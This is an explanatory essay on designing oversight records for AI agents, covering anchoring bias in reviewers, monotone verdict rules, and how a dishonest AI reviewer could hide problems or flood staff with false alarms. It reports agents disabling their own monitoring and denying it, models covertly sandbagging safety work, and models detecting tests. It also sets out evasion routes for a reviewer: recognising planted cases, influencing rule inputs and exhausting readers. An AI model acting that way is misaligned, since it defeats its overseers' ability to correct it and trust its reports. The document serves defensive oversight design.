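A more detailed scorer, which examined each question separately, also made no overclaims. But it classified the evidence correctly for only 56% of individual questions, and for only 25% of those about what operation the agent had requested, received permission for or carried out. It treated evidence as insufficient by default, which helps explain why it avoided overclaiming even though it was not good at identifying exactly what evidence was missing.

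For the refund case, the company could list the evidence that each question needs. Establishing whether the agent deleted test_refunds.py requires the file events. Establishing whether anyone asked for the deletion also requires the agent's original instruction and any later messages from the person who gave it. A fixed program can check that all these items are present before the case clears. If one is missing, the program can hold the case at review and name the item. A person still has to decide whether "clean up what we no longer need" covered the refund tests.

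## How annotations sway the people and models who read them

Suppose the manager in the refund case has every entry on screen but first reads the reviewer's sentence, "The deletion was requested in the task." The manager may then treat the engineer's note about the missing replacement as a leftover worry about something already decided, so the note no longer affects the outcome even though nobody has altered it.

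Annotations sway readers partly because of automation bias and anchoring, the pull of a first number or opinion on later judgments. Both biases affect people, and language models behave similarly.

### A judge that followed the score

*Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a research pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. A detector gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1. A language model, the judge, then reads the score and the evidence and decides whether to flag the transaction.

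The researchers gave the judge each of 76 sets of evidence twice, once with a score of 0.10 and once with 0.90, and changed nothing else. Some sets described money-laundering cases in plain language, and others came from real transactions whose features are anonymous numbers. The pipeline's own prompt included an instruction to match the verdict to a risk tier based on the score, while a neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate.

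The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model flagged a case when the score was 0.90 than when it was 0.10. A difference of 100 means the score alone determined the verdict.

| Model | Plain-language cases, pipeline prompt | Plain-language cases, neutral prompt | Real transactions, pipeline prompt | Real transactions, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
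| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Qwen2.5 14B never flagged any of those transactions, so the last zero is not a success. Following the score on real transactions is defensible, since the judge could make little of the anonymous features. The plain-language cases are the better test. When the score contradicted the facts in those cases, Llama 3.1 8B, the pipeline's usual judge, followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, compared with 16% for the larger Llama.

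The pipeline's final decisions barely changed. In a separate run on 120 cases, the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged nothing at scores of 0.1 and 0.3 and everything at 0.7 and 0.9, but the probability of a final flag changed by only 3.7 percentage points. A later check cancelled almost all of the judge's flags because the cited regulations did not support them. A fixed rule then flagged any transaction linked to a high-risk wallet, whatever the judge had concluded. This rule accounted for about 94% of the flags, by a measure that averages each component's effect over every combination of the others.

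So the rest of the pipeline limited the effect of the judge's bias, much as a monotone verdict would limit the effect of a reviewer's reassurance. The decisions were still not good, since on transactions from outside the wallet model's training data, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit ones and 18 of 48 licit ones.

Hiding the score from the judge did not fully remove its influence, because the agent that gathered the evidence had already seen it. Chaughule and colleagues could still use features such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors to predict fairly well whether a legitimate transaction had a high or low score. An oversight record has the same weakness if the reviewer chooses which entries the next reader sees.

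### Reassurance that stops the search

An annotation can also lead a reader to overlook a problem by suggesting there is nothing to find. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check answers that cited internet standards. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The models had the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new standards, and in some conditions a status line from a record of replacements.

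The researchers then deleted half the links from that record, so the line wrongly read "in force" for 24 replaced standards. The table shows how many of the 24 errors each model caught.

| Model | No status line | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", labelled an unverified note | "In force", with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
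| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The third column of numbers is the most worrying for an oversight record, because "no replacement recorded" was true. A "no_finding" annotation can likewise be accurate and still discourage the next reader from looking.

The models also objected to correct answers. Of the 48 answers that cited the current standard, they objected to 12 to 22 when shown an accurate status line and 10 to 22 when shown no line, so the line was probably not the cause. An accurate line reduced another kind of false alarm, in which a model mistook an updated standard for a replaced one. These fell from between 6 and 9 in 48 to between 0 and 4.

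Models seem to check alarms more carefully than reassurances. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven model configurations look for security flaws in C and C++ code, with notes from a code-analysis tool. Some notes falsely reported a missing safety check as present, and others reported an existing check as missing. The researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same operations.

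False reassurances significantly reduced the detection of real flaws for five of the eleven models, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. They raised one DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it. That model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false reassurances. It could therefore detect most of the false reassurances, but usually didn't verify them unless asked. Similarly, Dai and colleagues found that a model objected to an invented sentence only when they asked whether the record was faithful.

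If a reviewer writes "The deletion was requested in the task", a second model is less likely to check the claim than if the reviewer had written "Nobody requested this deletion", because the first claim is reassuring.

Earlier verdicts can have the same effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages that people had sorted by whether they complied with a company's rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the old label. When the researchers supplied a wrong label for the other messages, GPT-4.1 switched to it in 17 of the 167 cases it had otherwise judged correctly.

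### People who see the suggestion first

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to label themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. They chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing its suggestions, and 81% to 87% with the suggestions on screen. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. With suggestions, people worked no faster but felt more confident.

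Such labels are partly a matter of opinion, so the increase does not show how many suggestions were wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used questions with right answers. It asked 2,784 people to check figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Everyone saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot separate its influence from the difficulty of the task. Still, deciding whether "clean up what we no longer need" covered the refund tests is much more like applying the reporting rules than spotting swapped digits.

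Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was close to that of the others (68% against 66%). People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.

Annotations can sway experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

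| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Users might stop trusting an AI product that was wrong this often, so the size of the drop may differ in practice.

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version of the ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx puts the drop at 14 percentage points, from 84.9% with error-free advice.

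### When annotations help

These effects don't justify hiding annotations altogether. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts by attributes of the speaker, people labelling more than 10,000 items rarely applied a wrong label but often missed right ones. On a subset chosen because people and the model disagreed, the original labels often included only about half of the final labels. The model found some of the labels that people had missed.

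*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of an explanation matters. The study gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each and assigned them to one of four groups. One group worked without GPT-4. The other three saw either GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

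| What the radiologists saw | Change in accuracy compared with working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with the reasoning and 75% without. When the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant effect.

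The result still favours annotations that include reasoning a reader can check. It also suggests caution about a reviewer that lists five innocent explanations for a deletion, although the study did not test anything like that.

How much an annotation helps may also depend on who reads it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of diagnoses from a model improved the results of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the lists were biased.

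### Recording a judgment before the annotation appears

A company can keep much of the benefit by having people judge the case before they see the annotation. *WhoSaidIt* did this when people relabelled disputed items. Similarly, in the Hungarian breast-screening clinics, two radiologists read each mammogram before the AI's flag had any effect.

Forensic science has a version of this called sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA evidence in 2008. A crime-scene sample may be degraded or contain several people's DNA, so an analyst has to decide which signals are real. Someone who already knows the suspect's profile may be quicker to accept a faint signal that matches it. Under sequential unmasking, the analyst interprets the crime-scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Later versions let the analyst revise the interpretation,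 but the case file has to include the original, the revision and the reason.

An append-only record suits this method because nobody can quietly rewrite the first judgment. In the refund case, it would work like this:

1. The manager reads the agent's instruction, the deletion report and the engineer's note, with the annotations hidden.
2. The manager records a judgment and a reason, such as "Not authorised. The task doesn't mention refund tests as something to remove."
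3. The storage program files this as a human entry and then reveals the annotations.
4. The manager confirms or changes the judgment in a new entry, giving a reason for any change.

The verdict should stay at review until the fourth step, because the reviewer may have found a problem that the manager missed.

There is some evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it (Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Liu and Gao). This approach worked less well for models. When Liu and Gao had a model audit the code before it saw the notes, it caught only about 5 percentage points more of the flaws that came with false reassurances.

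The first judgment is independent only if the manager does not already know the reviewer's opinion. An email titled "Reviewer proposes dismissal" would reveal that opinion. So would a queue that contains only cases where the reviewer raised an alarm, so the company should mix in some others. The company should also have a fixed program choose the entries shown in the first step.

All this takes extra time, so a company that can't do it for every case could start with proposed dismissals, where a wrong annotation could lead a person to release a harmful change.

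### What to put on the screen

Once the annotations are visible, the rule entries and human entries should still appear first and in full. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of the experiments above varied the order of entries on a screen. But people cannot weigh an entry they never open, as happened with the original dashboard in the refund case. Showing entries in full still doesn't guarantee that readers will use them. When Liu and Gao printed the relevant line of code beside a false note, the model didn't use the contradiction between them.

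The label that marks an annotation as a model's work should also be visible, though it probably won't reduce the annotation's influence much, since the AI label changed little in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. A label about reliability may reduce it more. In the test with internet standards, the label "unverified note" restored most of the lost catches for three of the four models, but their false alarms also returned. It is unknown whether this label works as well on people.

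Agreeing should also take at least as much effort as disagreeing. If managers can accept a proposed dismissal with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, Beck and colleagues' results suggest that fewer will reject it. The screen should require a short reason either way and preselect nothing. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five people agreed on 38% of the model's labels when the interface had already highlighted them, compared with 8% when there were no suggestions.

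### Passing annotations to another model

A second model should receive an annotation as quoted data, separate from its instructions. For example, the program that builds the prompt could include this:

```json
{
  "entry": 3,
  "written_by": "reviewer model",
  "status": "unverified claim",
  "text": "The deletion was requested in the task."
}
```

The program should use a standard JSON library, which escapes quotation marks inside the text so that they cannot end the field early and make the rest of the annotation look like a human entry. The second model's instructions should state that nothing in the "text" field is a command.

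Quoting an annotation helps when it contains an order, such as "ignore entry 2", but does less to reduce anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues also had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a low earlier score in a separate block of metadata. Seven of the eight gave lower scores when the earlier score was there, though they had no instruction to follow it. A warning to disregard it did not help on the scoring task where the researchers tried it. On the labelled messages, a similar warning removed the average loss of accuracy, so a company would have to test any such warning on its own cases.

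Leaving the annotation out is more reliable when the second model does not need it. If the company wants a second opinion on whether anyone requested the deletion, it can send the second model only the original entries.

When the second model does need the annotation, a separate call can check its claims first. Liu and Gao tried this on 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired functions. One call compared each note with the code, and the next call received the notes and a list of those the code contradicted. On flawed functions with false reassurances, one model's accuracy rose from 54% to 66%, and it did not fall when the notes were true. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but this increase was not statistically significant. In earlier tests, showing the refuted claims worked better than silently removing them.

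Rewording the prompt was less dependable. Presenting reassurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the first set of functions, but on a new set the gain was only about 7 points and not significant.

### Comparing judgments before and after

A company can measure how much its annotations sway its staff. It needs past cases whose right answers it has established without the reviewer, and both correct and incorrect annotations for them. Each person judges a case, sees a randomly chosen annotation, and judges the case again. A comparison group judges the cases twice without seeing annotations, because some people would have changed their minds anyway.

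Here are invented results for 100 judgments in each group:

| What people saw before the second judgment | Right at first | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct annotation | 70 | 2 | 16 | 84 |
| Wrong annotation | 70 | 21 | 3 | 52 |
| No annotation | 70 | 3 | 5 | 72 |

Wrong annotations overturned 21 of 70 right judgments (30%), compared with 3 of 70 (4%) on a second look alone. Correct annotations left 12 more people right than a second look did, and wrong ones left 20 fewer. If a share q of the reviewer's annotations is wrong, the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

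12(1 − q) − 20q.

At q = 0.1 this is a gain of 8.8 points. The gain disappears at q = 12/32, or 37.5%.

That average weights a needless delay and a missed deletion equally, so the company should also calculate the result separately for annotations that reassure and those that raise an alarm. The average can also mislead if the reviewer's errors are deliberate rather than accidental, because a dishonest reviewer could save its wrong annotations for the cases that matter most.

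The test needs enough cases, because even if none of 30 right judgments changes to wrong, the true rate of such changes could still be about 10%. Recording a first judgment may itself protect people from being swayed, so another group should see the annotation from the start. Comparing that group with the others shows what the company gains by hiding annotations at first.

The first judgments are also the ones to use when measuring the reviewer's accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels scored an average of 0.47, where 1 is perfect, against labels from people who had not seen them. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen them.

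## What the rule guarantees against a capable, dishonest reviewer

A reviewer is dishonest if it hides problems it has noticed or makes claims that contradict what it has read, and capable if people tend to believe it. A company can measure how a reviewer's past annotations influenced its staff, but a dishonest reviewer could annotate a thousand cases accurately and mislead people about one. An append-only rule with a monotone verdict still provides some guarantee against such a reviewer, because the proof holds whatever the reviewer writes.

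### The guarantee and its proof

Let B be the rule entries and human entries about a case, and let a₁ to aₙ be the reviewer's annotations. The guarantee is

V(B ∪ {a₁, …, aₙ}) ≥ V(B).

Under a monotone verdict, one more annotation never makes the outcome more lenient. Adding the annotations one at a time therefore gives

V(B) ≤ V(B ∪ {a₁}) ≤ V(B ∪ {a₁, a₂}) ≤ … ≤ V(B ∪ {a₁, …, aₙ}).

In the refund case, the reviewer could add any number of persuasive annotations calling the deletion authorised, and the verdict would stay at review until a person acted.

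Most companies would want a stronger claim, that the outcome is at least as strict as if they had never installed the reviewer. Let B₀ be the entries that would exist without the reviewer, and V₀ the verdict function the company would use in that case. The stronger claim follows if B = B₀ and V = V₀, which assumes that the reviewer cannot affect the inputs to the rules, that human entries do not depend on its annotations, and that the verdict function stays fixed. In practice, someone must also read the case for a verdict of "review" to protect the company.

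Even a strict verdict can come too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping the request does not undo the action. The refund case avoids this problem because the verdict comes before anyone merges the change. But if an agent has already emailed a customer, a later verdict cannot unsend the email.

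### If the reviewer can reach the rules' inputs

The reviewer can lower the verdict by labelling a file "obsolete", but it can also do so in less obvious ways. For example, the reviewer might have permission to edit the list of folders that the file-watching program covers, or a rule might search a summary that the reviewer wrote.

What survives is the floor set by the other rules. Suppose the company has two rules for test files and takes the stricter outcome:

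| Rule | What it reads | Outcome without the label | Outcome after the reviewer labels the file obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test file disappeared | File events, except for obsolete files | Review | Clear |
| Fewer tests ran than last time | The test program's own count | Review | Review |

The second rule still keeps the case at review. If both rules skipped obsolete files, they would fail together, so the company should list each rule's inputs and trace their sources. It can rely only on the floor set by rules that the reviewer cannot influence.

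### If people would have decided differently

The experiments on anchoring suggest that the assumption about human entries will often fail. Suppose the fixed rules hold 100 harmful changes for review, and people wrongly dismiss 4 of them unaided but 30 after reading a false reassurance from the model reviewer. Then 26 more harmful changes reach the product than if the company had no model reviewer, even though the verdict function is monotone. The reviewer can also discourage someone from writing an objection, which leaves no trace.

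To get a flagged case dismissed, the dishonest reviewer still has to persuade a named person to sign the dismissal. The company keeps every signed dismissal and can find it later.

If people record a judgment before they see the annotations, the company can also require a second person to agree whenever someone's final judgment is more lenient than their initial one. The second person should decide without seeing the annotations. An annotation alone could then no longer turn an independent objection into a dismissal.

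### If nobody reads the alarm

Suppose the fixed rules raise 10 alarms in a week, all of them genuine, and the staff have time to read 50. Without a reviewer, they read all 10. A dishonest reviewer then adds 450 false alarms. Every verdict is at least as strict as before, but if the staff choose 50 of the 460 alarms at random, the expected number of genuine ones they read is

10 × 50/460 ≈ 1.1.

There is a 31% chance that they read none.

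The consequences depend on what happens to the 410 unread cases. If they stay at review, the harmful changes stay out of the product, but so do hundreds of harmless ones, and a manager under pressure may eventually clear the backlog in bulk. If the company's software clears any case that nobody has read within a week, about nine harmful changes go through. A reviewer with no power to dismiss alarms would then, in effect, have dismissed nearly all of them by using up the staff's time. Cases should therefore never clear because a deadline has passed.

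A reserved queue solves the problem in the example. The staff first read every case that a fixed rule flagged, whether or not the reviewer has commented on it, and spend their remaining time on the reviewer's own alarms. They read all 10 genuine alarms and 40 of the 450 others. In general, suppose there are R rule alarms and N added alarms, and the staff have time to read C alarms. If they choose at random, they read about CR/(R + N) of the rule alarms, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. With a reserved queue, they read R or C of the rule alarms, whichever is smaller, however large N gets.

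Real fixed rules also raise false alarms, and the reserved queue needs room for those too. In the earlier example with 10,000 actions, the rules raised about 9 genuine alarms and 100 false ones. Reading 50 of these alarms would cover only about 4 of the genuine ones, even if the reviewer added nothing.

The queue also does little to find the genuine alarms among those the reviewer raises. If 5 of the 450 were genuine, reading 40 at random would find about 0.4 of them on average. Letting the reviewer rank its alarms would help if it were honest, but a dishonest one could put the genuine alarms last. The company can therefore keep choosing a share of the readings at random, and have someone investigate any sudden rise in the number of alarms.

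### If the verdict function changes

The inequality has the same function V on both sides. Companies change their verdict functions, often for good reasons, and annotations can supply those reasons. If forty annotations in a row describe deletion alarms as needless, an engineer may switch off the deletion rule. This lowers the floor, even though every verdict before and after the change satisfies the inequality.

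The guarantee still holds within each version of the function, but it does not limit how much more lenient the next version may be. Before approving the change, someone therefore has to compare the two versions on old cases, using evidence that doesn't come from the reviewer.

Automatic tuning makes this easy to overlook. Wahi describes a system that improved an AI agent's instructions by comparing its answers with reference labels. A data-loading bug had labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the system counted this as an error and removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The bug did this by accident, but a company that tunes its fixed rules to agree with the reviewer's annotations would give a dishonest reviewer the same influence.

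An agent with access to the code can weaken a check more directly. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work and that one then falsely denied it. Neither the reviewer nor the agents it reviews should be able to change the verdict function.

### A floor promises no detection

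Even if every assumption holds, a reviewer that returned "no_finding" for every case would satisfy the guarantee. The verdict would always equal V(B). If such a reviewer had replaced Claude Opus in Yang's tests, the share of harmful actions missed would have risen from 1.3% to 13.4%, the share that the rules missed on their own.

A selective reviewer would be harder to notice. It could match the 1.3% across a large test and still report none of the harmful actions of one particular kind. The guarantee would still hold, because its baseline is having no reviewer, which would also have missed those actions.

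There is some evidence that current models leave out what they should report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a model increasingly took improper shortcuts without mentioning them. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses signs that one of OpenAI's models quietly held back on safety research. Neither case involves a reviewer hiding problems in an oversight record, so it is unclear how often a reviewer would do this, but a company would be unwise to assume it never happens.

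### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied what a reader can infer when someone with a stake in the outcome chooses what to disclose. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a buyer can treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose a product has one of four equally common grades, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The seller knows the grade, can prove it at no cost and cannot make false claims.

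If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect an average grade of 2.5, so sellers of grades 3 and 4 would do better by proving their grade. The remaining silent sellers would average 1.5, so sellers of grade 2 would prove their grade too, and buyers would infer that any seller who stayed silent had grade 1.

A company can apply this where a harmless case would leave something easy to prove. In the refund case, it can ask the reviewer to quote the instruction that authorised the deletion. If there is one, the reviewer can easily quote it, and a program can check the quotation. The company can treat a missing quotation as a sign of a problem and keep the case at review. It should still have a person read any quotation it receives, because a genuine one, such as "clean up what we no longer need", may not authorise the deletion.

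Hidden findings are different because a reviewer usually has no simple way to prove that nothing is wrong. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence no longer reliably signals bad news when the sender may have nothing to report. If investors do not know whether a company's manager has private information, they cannot tell a manager who has none from one who is hiding bad news.

How much stays hidden depends on how likely the manager is to be informed. Suppose a company's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the manager learns it with probability p. An informed manager stays silent if the value is below some cutoff t. At exactly t, disclosure and silence are equally good, so t must equal the value that investors expect when they hear nothing:

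t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

The first term in the numerator comes from uninformed managers, whose companies are worth 0.5 on average, and the second from informed managers with values below t, which average t/2. Solving for t gives

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If managers are informed half the time (p = 0.5), they hide values below 0.41. At p = 0.9, they hide values below 0.24. The cutoff reaches zero only at p = 1, which is the result Grossman and Milgrom found.

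A reviewer can withhold a problem by entering "no_finding", just as it could by staying silent. A compulsory entry shows that a review took place, but not whether the reviewer noticed anything. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases contain a problem, no fixed rule has flagged any of the 1,000, and the reviewer notices 8 of the 10.

| Reviewer | Alarms | "no_finding" entries | Problems among the "no_finding" entries |
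|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 992 | 2 |
| Hides everything | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |

A "no_finding" entry looks the same whichever reviewer wrote it. A company that treated every such entry as a sign of a problem would have to read all 1,000 cases, the work it bought the reviewer to avoid.

Dye's result suggests asking narrower questions. A capable reviewer might honestly miss a problem when asked "Is anything wrong?", but it would rarely make an honest mistake when asked "Which test files disappeared?" A wrong answer to the second question is therefore more suspicious, although the company first has to discover that it is wrong.

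### Claims that nobody can verify

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that senders could stay silent but could not lie. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied senders who can make unverifiable claims without penalty. In a version of their main example adapted to the reviewer, the seriousness of a case, s, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only the reviewer knows s. The reader wants to choose a response as close to s as possible, while the reviewer would prefer the more lenient response s − b.

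Precise reports are not credible here. If b is 0.1 and the reader believed whatever number the reviewer gave, the reviewer would report 0.6 when s was 0.7. The reviewer can still credibly give a vaguer report, such as whether s is below or above 0.7. The reader then responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. When s is exactly 0.7, the reviewer would like a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between them. It prefers the lower response when s is below 0.7 and the higher one when s is above, so it has no reason to misreport.

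Once b reaches 0.25, no report carries any information, and the reader does best to ignore them all.

"The deletion was requested in the task" is largely a claim of this kind. A program can verify the quotation attached to it, but not whether the reviewer has interpreted the quotation correctly. If the reviewer's aims are far from the company's, the sentence deserves no weight as reassurance, and a monotone verdict already gives it none. The anchoring experiments found that human readers are worse at ignoring such claims, so the theory's predictions about them are probably too optimistic. The theory also assumes that the reader knows b, but a company can't directly measure how far its reviewer's aims differ from its own.

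A false annotation can also be an honest mistake. One of Wahi's model judges gave 4 out of 5 to a software library that contained production credentials and silently discarded every error. The judge had examined the error handling and praised it as defensive. A dishonest reviewer could have written the same praise, and the company needs the same protection against both.

### Planting cases with known answers

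Since the guarantee does not reveal hidden findings, the company has to look for them separately. Rereading random "no_finding" cases works well if the reviewer hides problems often, but badly if harmful actions are rare. In the example with 10,000 actions, the rules leave about 1.3 harmful actions among the roughly 9,900 they do not flag. Rereading 300 of these at random has about a 4% chance of finding a harmful one.

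The company can get around this by planting cases whose answers it already knows. For example, it could select 60 old cases in which someone later found a harmful action, restore them to how they looked before the discovery, and mix them with the reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer raises an alarm in all 60, its true miss rate on cases like these is probably below about 5%.

Before the test, the company should write down the answers, add a long random value and give an outside party a hash of both, so that nobody can later change the answers to fit the results. After the test, a fixed program should add an entry marking each case as planted. Otherwise someone might mistake the case for a real incident.

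PROCTOR's canary cases have a different purpose, which is to detect cheating. One of the 47 tests in a contract-review suite mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, so an honest agent would fail it. Some agents passed all 47 tests because they had found saved files containing the expected answers. With the same instructions but no access to files, the score was 68.1%. Wahi now plants such impossible tests and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating.

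These canaries test the agent under evaluation, not whether a reviewer reports problems, but the same idea can help protect the answer key. The company could include ten ordinary cases and toss a coin to set each one's answer in the key to "alarm" or "no_finding". A reviewer that had not seen the key would match all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts (1/2¹⁰).

A serious weakness of planted cases is that the reviewer may recognise them. Suppose it hides half of the problems it finds in real cases, but recognises 80% of the planted cases and always reports those. The company would measure a miss rate of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, a fifth of the true rate. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. Old cases from the company's own work should be harder to recognise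 than invented ones, but the company cannot be sure they are.

Wahi acknowledges a similar limit for canaries. An agent that cheated selectively could fail the impossible test on purpose, although Wahi has not seen this happen.

The company should also avoid tuning the reviewer on its planted cases. Wahi's team adjusted a judge's instructions on 15 sets of code until it agreed exactly with the human ratings 80% of the time. On all 54 sets, the judge agreed exactly only 51.9% of the time with the same instructions.

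Missing a planted case is therefore good evidence of a problem with the reviewer, either dishonesty or lack of skill, but catching one is much weaker evidence that the reviewer reports what it finds elsewhere.

### Replaying the record without annotations

A company can also test what the annotations did to its past verdicts. Because the record still contains every entry, a fixed program can remove the annotations and recompute each outcome. In the refund case, with the payments lead's later dismissal as entry 5, the results are:

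| Entries the program uses | Verdict |
|---|---|
| All five | Clear |
| 1, 2 and 5, without the reviewer's annotations | Clear |
| 1 and 2, without the lead's dismissal either | Review |

Comparing the first two rows tests the program. If removing annotations ever makes a verdict stricter, the verdict function is not monotone. This replay would have revealed the flaw in the company's original function, which read only the newest entry.

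The third row shows the reviewer's possible influence on people. The case cleared only because the payments lead dismissed the flag after reading the reviewer's proposal. The lead had also run test_billing.py, so the decision may well be right. To check it, the company can have someone who has not seen the proposal judge the case again, and it now has a list of such cases to sample from. To produce the list, the storage program has to record when it showed each person the annotations.

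Another version reruns the fixed rules on the stored file events, without any labels or settings that the reviewer wrote. If a rule returns a stricter outcome than it did originally, the reviewer could influence the rule's input. The rerun should also leave out derived entries, such as a script's "Deletion authorised: yes".

Replays require little beyond computing time, except for the cases that people judge again. But they cannot find hidden problems, because removing a false "no_finding" does not change the verdict.

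### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer might report a problem that the first one hid. It cannot lower the floor under a monotone verdict, but reading its alarms takes time. The second reviewer should see only the original entries.

Comparing two reviewers also gives an estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 genuine problems, the second finds 20, and 15 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems. If it also found half of all the problems, there are 40 in total. The two reviewers found 35 different problems between them, so both missed about 5.

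That estimate assumes that the reviewers miss problems independently, but models tend to miss the same ones. If both also ignored the same 20 problems, the true total would be 60, but the estimate would still be 40. The method therefore can't detect a deliberate omission that both reviewers share. Having a person judge some of the cases provides a better comparison than using another copy of the same model, but it costs much more.

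Another option is to give the second reviewer a different task. Wahi proposes splitting a judge into four roles, including a Challenger that only looks for defects and does not decide how much they matter. If another role confirms a critical resource leak, for example, a fixed cap limits the robustness score to 2 out of 5. This fits a monotone verdict well because the extra role can only make the result stricter. Wahi has not tested the design and warns that arguments between models can increase confidence without improving accuracy.

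### False comfort or a cheap floor

Critics could say that the rule protects a company where the company needs the least help. The floor covers cases that a fixed rule or a person has already flagged. A capable, dishonest reviewer would do the most damage in cases that no rule flags, and there the guarantee allows the reviewer to say nothing. Managers who hear that "the reviewer cannot make things worse" may also conclude that the cases it passed are safe.

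A company that installs a reviewer may cut other checks, which would make oversight worse. Suppose its staff used to reread a tenth of the cases that no rule had flagged. If those cases contained 20 harmful changes a year and the staff recognised every one they saw, they would catch about 2. The company then stops the rereading to save money. If the reviewer flags none of the harmful changes, the company catches none of the 20. The verdict function is still monotone, but staff no longer write the entries they would have written without the reviewer.

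The floor is, however, very easy to implement. Taking the strictest outcome needs a line or two of code, and a reserved queue needs only a rule about what to read first. The floor also protects against honest mistakes, garbled output and badly written instructions, all of which are probably more common than deliberate dishonesty.

The floor also does not depend on catching the reviewer misbehaving. That matters more if UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is right that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Its accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The same trend makes planted cases and second reviewers less dependable, so a company cannot count on them to fill the gap the floor leaves.

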